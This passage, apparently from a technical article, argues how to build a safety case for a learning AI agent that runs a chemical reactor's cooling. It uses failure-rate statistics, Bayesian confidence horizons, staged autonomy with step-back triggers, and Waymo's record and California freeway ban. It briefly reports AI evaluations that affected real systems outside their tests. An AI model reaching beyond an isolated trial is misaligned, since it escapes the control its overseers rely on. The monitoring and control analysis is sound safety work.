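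Finally, agents with the same approved weights can behave differently at each site. Suppose one plant has received only mild raw material for its last 50 batches, and its agent has learned that low coolant flow is enough. An agent at another plant, which has received reactive material, uses high flow. If both plants then receive a reactive shipment, only the first is in danger. An accident investigator who has the weights but not the log cannot reproduce the agent's decision, so each plant should store the exact input behind every action. The agents would also share any blind spot from their training, even if they behaved differently.

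### Claim 1: the context is fixed, and the result is safe

The first way to build a safety case is to stop the agent from learning. The owner freezes 50 chosen records along with the weights and tests them together as a single controller. The agent still needs the readings from the current batch, but the owner clears them when the batch ends, so every batch starts from the same input. If the agent draws its actions at random, the tests must use the same random procedure as operation.

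This claim is the easiest to support, because it needs only the 300 supervised batches that the safety case already requires for the crossing rate. Those batches also test any learning within a batch, since that learning starts afresh each time. But they take nearly two years, and scale builds up in the jacket during that time. If the owner replaced the 50 records after every 50 batches, no version of the system would last the 300 batches needed to test it. Each replacement would also need approval as a change to the system.

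The claim also does not carry over between plants. If twenty plants have different records, the owner has twenty controllers to test. The owner could give them all the same 50 records, but that would remove most of the reason for using in-context learning.

### Claim 2: no permitted action can cause a runaway

The owner can instead let the context grow and restrict what the agent may do. The safety evidence then concerns the limits and the equipment, so it remains valid whatever the agent reads in its log. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that safety for software agents should come from the system around the model.

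An assessor can test the claim without the agent by replacing it with a controller that always chooses the hottest setting the limits allow. In the simplified reactor, hotter is always worse, so if this controller cannot cause a runaway, neither can the agent, whatever its log contains. One such test starts at 125°C and uses the barrier rule described earlier, which restricts the coolant setting more tightly as the mixture approaches 135°C. With a clean jacket, the temperature rises slowly towards 135°C and never passes it. With a scaled jacket, it passes 140°C after 70 minutes.

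The limits therefore have to suit the worst jacket the operating conditions allow, and someone has to measure the jacket regularly. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) similarly states that limits that adapt to changing circumstances work only if the system detects the change accurately, the limits are valid, and at least one safe action or fallback is available.

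The learned shield that Kwon and colleagues tested is weaker evidence for this claim. It reads the same history as the agent and shares part of its network, so a false record could mislead both. By default, it only makes risky actions less likely. A stricter version, which rejected risky actions whenever it had an alternative, raised costs on one of the robots. The researchers say their analysis does not certify the safety of the complete system.

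### Claim 3: the agent learns safely at nearly every site

The remaining approach tests the learning itself, with each site as one trial. The agent starts at every site with the same weights and records, then runs for a fixed number of batches while its context grows. The trial fails if a runaway occurs in any batch, including the first.

The arithmetic is the same as for batches. If the agent would fail at 5% of all such sites, the chance that 59 in a row pass is

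0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

This is just under 0.05, so 59 clean sites support the claim that fewer than 5% of sites would fail, at 95% confidence. With 58 sites, the result is just over 0.05.

| Sites tested | Sites that failed | Upper bound on the share of failing sites |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |
| about 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

A bound of 5% is weak for such a large effort. If the true share were 5%, twenty new plants would have a 64% chance of at least one failure. The test would also cause about three runaways on average, so nobody could run it on full-size reactors without other protection.

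Repeated runs on the same tasks do not replace more tasks, just as more batches from the supplier's 15 plants would not replace more plants. In most of their experiments, Kwon and colleagues ran each distilled agent 15 times on each of 30 test tasks. Those 450 runs show how reliably the agent learned on the 30 tasks, but for a claim about new tasks the sample size is 30. Even a perfect record would leave an upper bound of almost 10% on the failure rate for new tasks.

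The bound also applies only to sites from the same population as those tested, so testing 59 plants that use one manufacturer's vessel gives no bound for plants that use another's. A simulator can easily produce 30,000 sites, but they represent only the reactors its designers thought of. The test at each site must also run longer than the period the agent's memory covers, or it will miss what happens when old records drop out.

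The second and third claims work better together. If outside limits and emergency cooling already prevent runaways, the owner can redefine a failed site as one that crosses 140°C more than, say, twice in its first 100 batches. The test then measures something the agent controls, and a failure means losing some batches instead of a vessel.

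## Widening operation in stages

Much of the evidence the reactor's safety case needs can come only from batches the agent runs, so the owner has to decide how much the agent may do while that evidence builds up. The usual approach is to start where its mistakes have no effect and give it more control as its record grows. In Google's data-centre cooling and at the ENEOS distillation column, AI first recommended settings and later applied them.

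### Six stages for the reactor

The first stage is replay, in which engineers feed the agent the logs of old batches one reading at a time and record the coolant setting it proposes at each step. They choose batches that the agent never trained on and include every near miss. If an operator once stopped a dangerous rise by opening the valve at 2:15, the agent should propose more coolant by 2:15. Replay takes little effort, but when the agent proposes a different flow from the operator's, the log doesn't show what that flow would have done.

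During silent running, the agent receives live readings and writes its proposals to a file. This exposes problems that don't show up in tidy logs, such as readings that arrive late or an agent that takes six minutes to make a decision due in five. Operators should not see the proposals, because they might adjust their own settings in response. Silent running also can't show how the agent would handle conditions that only its own choices would produce. For example, if the agent would let the mixture drift up to 132°C over an hour but the operators hold it at 125°C, the agent is never tested on the hotter mixture.

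Neither stage is safe if the agent can move the valve. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some AI evaluations that year had affected real systems outside the test, so an owner has to show that a trial is isolated. Engineers can send test commands and confirm that the valve stays still. They should also look for indirect routes, such as a shared database from which the plant's controller reads its settings.

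Next, the operators see the agent's advice and decide whether to follow it. The share they reject and their reasons for rejecting it are evidence about the agent. That evidence is useless if they approve everything, so the owner should plant bad recommendations in a training simulator and count how many the operators catch.

In supervised action, the agent moves the valve while an operator watches, ready to take over. This works only if the operator stays alert and the agent's failures develop slowly enough for the operator to stop them. The next stage is limited autonomy, which restricts the agent to one recipe, one plant and a narrow range of coolant flow. The final stage is wider use.

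| Stage | What the owner measures | Entry condition | Trigger for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on logs | Response to recorded near misses; proposals the safety filter would reject | A fixed version of the agent, and logs it has not trained on | The agent responds too late to any near miss |
| Silent running | Late or missing proposals; disagreements with the operator | A timely response to every recorded near miss | Live conditions that the replay logs did not contain |
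| Advice only | Recommendations rejected, and why | 50 batches with no unexplained dangerous proposal | Accepted advice leads to a crossing of 140°C, or operators miss planted errors |
| Supervised action | Crossings; operator interventions; response times | An explanation for every rejection, successful drills, and tested emergency cooling | An intervention that nobody can explain, or three crossings in any 50 batches |
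| Limited autonomy | Crossings; filter corrections; forecast errors | 300 supervised batches without a crossing | Three crossings in any 50 batches, or forecast errors beyond the tested margin |
| Wider use | The same at each plant, and runaways across all plants | Tests in each new condition, and enough confidence for the planned amount of operation | A fault at one plant that others could share |

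The numbers are examples, but the owner should set them before the agent starts. After a runaway at any stage, the agent goes back to replay. After a lesser problem, it should return to the stage that can test the cause. For example, it should return to replay after a wrong response to a known situation, and to silent running after late readings.

An agent that crosses the limit in 1% of batches would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 clean batches, as intended, but one with a tenth of that crossing rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. The owner could instead plan from the start to run 473 batches and allow at most one crossing, which supports the same claim. If the owner switched to that rule only after a crossing in the first 300 batches, an agent with a 1% crossing rate would have about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

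Moving back to an earlier stage also needs preparation. After a year of autonomy, operators may be out of practice at running the reactor, and they would have to take over just when something had gone wrong. The owner could have them run one batch in ten by hand, which would reduce yield somewhat but keep them in practice.

### Why operation alone proves so little

The stages limit harm while evidence accumulates, but evidence about very rare accidents accumulates too slowly to be conclusive. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover the 275 million fatality-free miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

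Prior confidence shortens the test, though less than one might hope. The 69-million-mile figure assumes that the assessor is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target, which is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. To be cautious, suppose that otherwise they are only just worse than the target, since cars like that are the hardest to tell from acceptable ones. They would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, compared with 99% for the very safe cars. After a clean record, the assessor's confidence is

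(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 95%

So 69 million miles of driving raise the assessor's confidence by five percentage points. Most of the assessor's total confidence was in place before the first mile and had to come from sources other than driving.

### Confidence in the next stretch of operation

Bishop and colleagues suggest that an owner deciding about next year needs to know only how likely the system is to get through that year without a mishap, which is a more modest question than its mishap rate over its whole life. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, gives a lower limit on that probability without requiring a full prior.

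The assessor supplies one number, P, the prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause a mishap. With probability 1 − P it has such a fault, which causes a mishap in each batch with an unknown probability q.

Suppose the system has completed T batches without a mishap. A faulty system would have managed this with probability

x = (1 − q)ᵀ

The owner now wants to run r times as many batches again. A faulty system would get through both the past and the future batches with probability x^(1+r), while a system without a fault is certain to. Bayes' rule divides the probability of getting through everything by the probability of getting through the past:

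confidence = (P + (1 − P)x^(1+r)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Because q is unknown, x is too, so the method uses the value of x between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest confidence. Spreading the prior over several possible values of q cannot lower the confidence further. The curve of x^(1+r) bends upwards, so for a given average of x, the average of x^(1+r) is smallest when x has a single value.

With P = 0.9 and r = 1, the lowest point is at x = 0.49:

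(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.24) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49) ≈ 97%

With r = 5, it is at x = 0.69, and the confidence is 94%. The confidence never drops below P, however large r becomes.

For the reactor, P is the owner's confidence that the agent, confined by its limits and backed by the emergency cooling, cannot cause a runaway. After 1,000 clean batches, the owner can be at least 97% confident that the next 1,000 will pass without a runaway, and at least 94% confident that the next 5,000 will. The worst case for the next 1,000 is a fault that causes a runaway in about 1 batch in 1,400. A fault that caused runaways much more often would probably have caused one already, and one that caused them much less often would probably not cause one in the next 1,000 batches.

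The 3/p rule, which ignores the prior, gives a far more pessimistic prediction. A thousand clean batches rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 330, and an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of completing the next 1,000 without a failure. Bishop and colleagues consider predictions from such a bound needlessly pessimistic because they leave out the chance that the system has no fault.

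They also calculated how much prior confidence an assessor needs for a given claim:

| Future operation compared with past | P needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| Five times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| A hundred times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

After 1,000 clean batches, an owner who was only 50% sure beforehand that the agent had no dangerous fault can be 95% confident that the next 200 will also be clean. For a hundred times as much operation, the past record adds almost nothing, so the owner must start out about as confident as they need to end up. This is a good reason to widen operation in small steps.

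Before the first batch there is no record, so the owner's confidence is just P. If P is 90%, the chance of a runaway in that batch could be as high as 10%. The calculation cannot make an agent's first trials safe, so that protection has to come from the operator, the limits and the emergency cooling.

### From one plant to ten

The confidence horizon is the number of future batches for which the required confidence holds. How long it lasts depends on how quickly the company completes them.

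If the reactor runs eight-hour batches around the clock, it completes about 1,000 in a year. After one clean year, a horizon of 5,000 batches lasts that plant five years. If ten plants then run the same agent, they complete 5,000 batches in six months. (At T2's busiest pace, the 1,000 batches would take more than six years, and the horizon would last one plant 32 years and ten plants about three.)

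The horizon lengthens again if nothing goes wrong. After six trouble-free months at ten plants, the record is 6,000 batches, which supports another 30,000, or three years of operation at all ten. The owner should set the shortest acceptable horizon in advance, since people need time to investigate a warning and change course before the horizon runs out.

Expanding gradually makes the drop smaller. When a company adds plants at a steady rate from the beginning, total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching k + 1 times the past total then takes only √(k + 1) times as long, so the horizon in calendar time is

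(√(k + 1) − 1) × time so far

where k is the horizon divided by past operation. With k = 5, one clean year supports about 17 more months instead of five years. Bishop and colleagues also simulated a small fleet of industrial vehicles. Five vehicles ran for two years, and then ten more joined every month. The horizon dropped to 10 months. When only three joined each month during the first year of expansion, it never fell below 15.4 months.

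For the reactor, this arithmetic works only if the ten plants resemble the first. Bishop and colleagues similarly warn about using summer driving to predict winter accidents. The agent should therefore repeat the silent and supervised stages at each new plant, even if it already runs well elsewhere.

### Where the calculation stops working

The least plausible input is a substantial chance that the system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues accept this assumption for very simple systems, such as a safety monitor that brakes for fixed obstacles, but not in general for the control functions of self-driving cars, which are complex and rely heavily on machine learning. The reactor's owner could defend it more easily for physical limits and a pressure switch than for the agent.

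In their weaker version, P is the confidence that the mishap rate is below some very small number. This works as long as a rate that low adds negligible risk over the horizon. If the owner is 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in a million, a rate within that bound adds at most half a percentage point of risk over 5,000 batches. Being 90% confident in the target of 1 in 10,000 isn't enough, because an agent that only just met it would have a 39% chance of a runaway in those 5,000 batches. Under the weaker version, running without a mishap also can't show that the rate is lower than the chosen number, however long the run. Justifying a lower number takes other evidence, such as further simulation and verification.

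Engineers can also choose P badly. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software, despite expensive development and verification, had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. They say that deciding how much confidence such work deserves is a separate problem.

A single accident removes all the confidence that the method provides. That is a sensible response to an early accident, but large fleets will eventually have accidents even if they are acceptably safe. Once there have been many, ordinary statistics can estimate the rate, but the method does not yet cover the period when there have been only one or two.

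A thousand supervised batches without a mishap are evidence of how safely the agent works with an operator who can intervene. When the operator leaves, the mishap rate may rise even though the agent has not changed. Before using those batches as evidence that the agent can work unsupervised, the owner should examine every intervention and count it as a mishap unless there is good evidence that the limits or the emergency cooling would have prevented one.

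### Koopman's objection

The vehicle-safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that testing without mishaps does not by itself justify more testing on the public. His *SCSC Talk* (2022) argues that building confidence from mishap-free miles exposes other road users to undue risk, and that adding a "probably perfect" argument, a prior like P, does not solve the problem. He makes the same criticism of phased deployment when developers use it to argue that a software update is safe. The outline of the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), concludes that "safety testing" without a driver is unsafe.

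The reactor figures partly support this objection. In the worst case for the next 1,000 batches, the first 1,000 raised the owner's confidence that the agent has no dangerous fault from 90% to about 95%. If the fault exists, each further step is another chance for it to cause a runaway. Small steps limit the risk of each one, but an owner who keeps taking them will eventually discover any such fault through an accident. People near the plant bear that risk without having chosen P.

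Koopman proposes relying on the safety case instead, widening operation as the argument for safety grows stronger. The earlier article *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes basing the decision to deploy on testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture, because miles driven are not enough.

The two approaches can lead to different decisions from the same record. Suppose two agents have each completed 1,000 batches without a runaway. The safety filter never had to correct the first agent, but it corrected the second twelve times, always in the last hour of a batch, and nobody knows why. Counting runaways gives both agents the same horizon. In a safety case, the twelve corrections count as evidence against a claim, so the second agent cannot move to the next stage until engineers have explained them.

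Bishop and colleagues are closer to Koopman than the objection suggests. They require substantial confidence from design and verification before any operation, and they thank Koopman for comments on earlier versions of their work. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can reliably quantify that confidence. For the reactor, it seems best to use the safety case to decide whether the agent may take the next step, and to use the horizon only as an upper limit on the step's length. An error in P can then make a step too long, but it can't lead to approval of a step that the rest of the evidence doesn't support.

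### An agent that changes between steps

All these calculations assume that the mishap rate stays constant. Bishop and colleagues say this is certain only if neither the system nor its use changes, and they would apply the model to self-driving cars only for the short periods between upgrades. An agent that learns from every batch has no such periods because it keeps changing.

Past evidence can still count if the owner shows that each change leaves the agent at least as safe. In that case the old record is, if anything, too pessimistic about the new version. But the owner is never completely sure. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an update introduces no new danger, and that updates are independent in this respect. After one update, the 97% confidence in the next 1,000 batches becomes at least

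0.99 × 0.974 ≈ 96%

After twelve monthly updates, the same calculation gives

0.99¹² × 0.974 ≈ 86%

To stay at 96% after twelve updates, the owner would need to be 99.9% sure of each one. Frequent small updates therefore weaken the record faster than a few well-tested ones, unless small changes are much easier to check.

Repairs also count as changes, so a repaired agent should have to requalify for its current stage of operation. After a near miss, engineers usually look for the cause and retrain the agent. Bishop and colleagues caution that in machine-learning systems such repairs may make the mishap rate fluctuate without any lasting improvement.

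The most practical approach is to freeze the agent within each stage and let a copy learn from the records. The new version can then go through replay in a few days and run silently while the old one stays in control. The number of supervised batches it needs depends on what changed, and a change control plan can set that number in advance.

### How Waymo widened its service

Waymo's robotaxis are the largest test of this approach so far. The company enters new territory in steps, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its staff published comparisons with human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles and again after 56.7 million. By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million, about 90% of it in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. In September,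 Waymo completed more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Crashes | Difference from human drivers | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% lower | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% lower | 841 |
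| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% lower | 357 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% lower | 87 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% lower | 56 |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

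The total is also close to the 275 million miles needed to show parity on deaths, but it does not establish parity. The calculation assumes no fatalities and an unchanged system, whereas Waymo's total pools many software versions. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. It argues in a safety case before release that a new version is safe enough, and uses the crash data only afterwards, to check the process.

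The podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) raises further problems, including changing software, weak human baselines and the danger to other road users when a robotaxi stops unexpectedly. It also points out that empty cars have no occupants to injure, and Hubbard reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone inside or outside its cars, and that airbags open whether or not a car is occupied. Airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain little of the difference.

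A harder objection to answer is that past results do not prove safety at a much larger scale or in new cities. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of rare situations into real problems. A situation that one car would encounter once in a thousand years comes up about once a year in a fleet of a thousand. In a reply to a reader, Koopman calls Waymo's claims overstated and says it will take years to learn how safe robotaxis are at scale. Meanwhile, he expects the public to judge them by individual incidents.

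Growth can also increase the number of crashes even as each mile becomes safer. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile fell. An owner who watches only the rate would miss the increase in crashes that the city's residents face. This is another reason to limit the total number of mishaps across a fleet as well as the rate.

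### A step back from the freeways

Waymo had allowed its cars onto freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Paoletto reports that the department acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no injuries or collisions.

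Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too, although the order covered only California. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems on highways had halted the company's freeway rides in the state for the second time in 2026.

Much of this response shows how a step back should work. A series of near misses triggered it, so nobody had to be hurt first. The restriction applied to the conditions in which the problem arose, and the cars could continue on ordinary streets. Pausing in the other cities made sense because a fault in shared software could appear in any of them.

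But Waymo's excellent record on surface streets was little help in predicting the incursions, since it did not cover freeway construction zones. The regulator issued the order after the company's own corrections had failed to stop them. A plan for reducing an agent's autonomy therefore needs to include a test of what the agent failed at, which it must pass before regaining that autonomy. If the reactor agent lost its autonomy because it responded too slowly when the coolant warmed up, it would have to handle warm coolant in replay, and then under supervision in summer, rather than just complete another 300 clean batches in winter.
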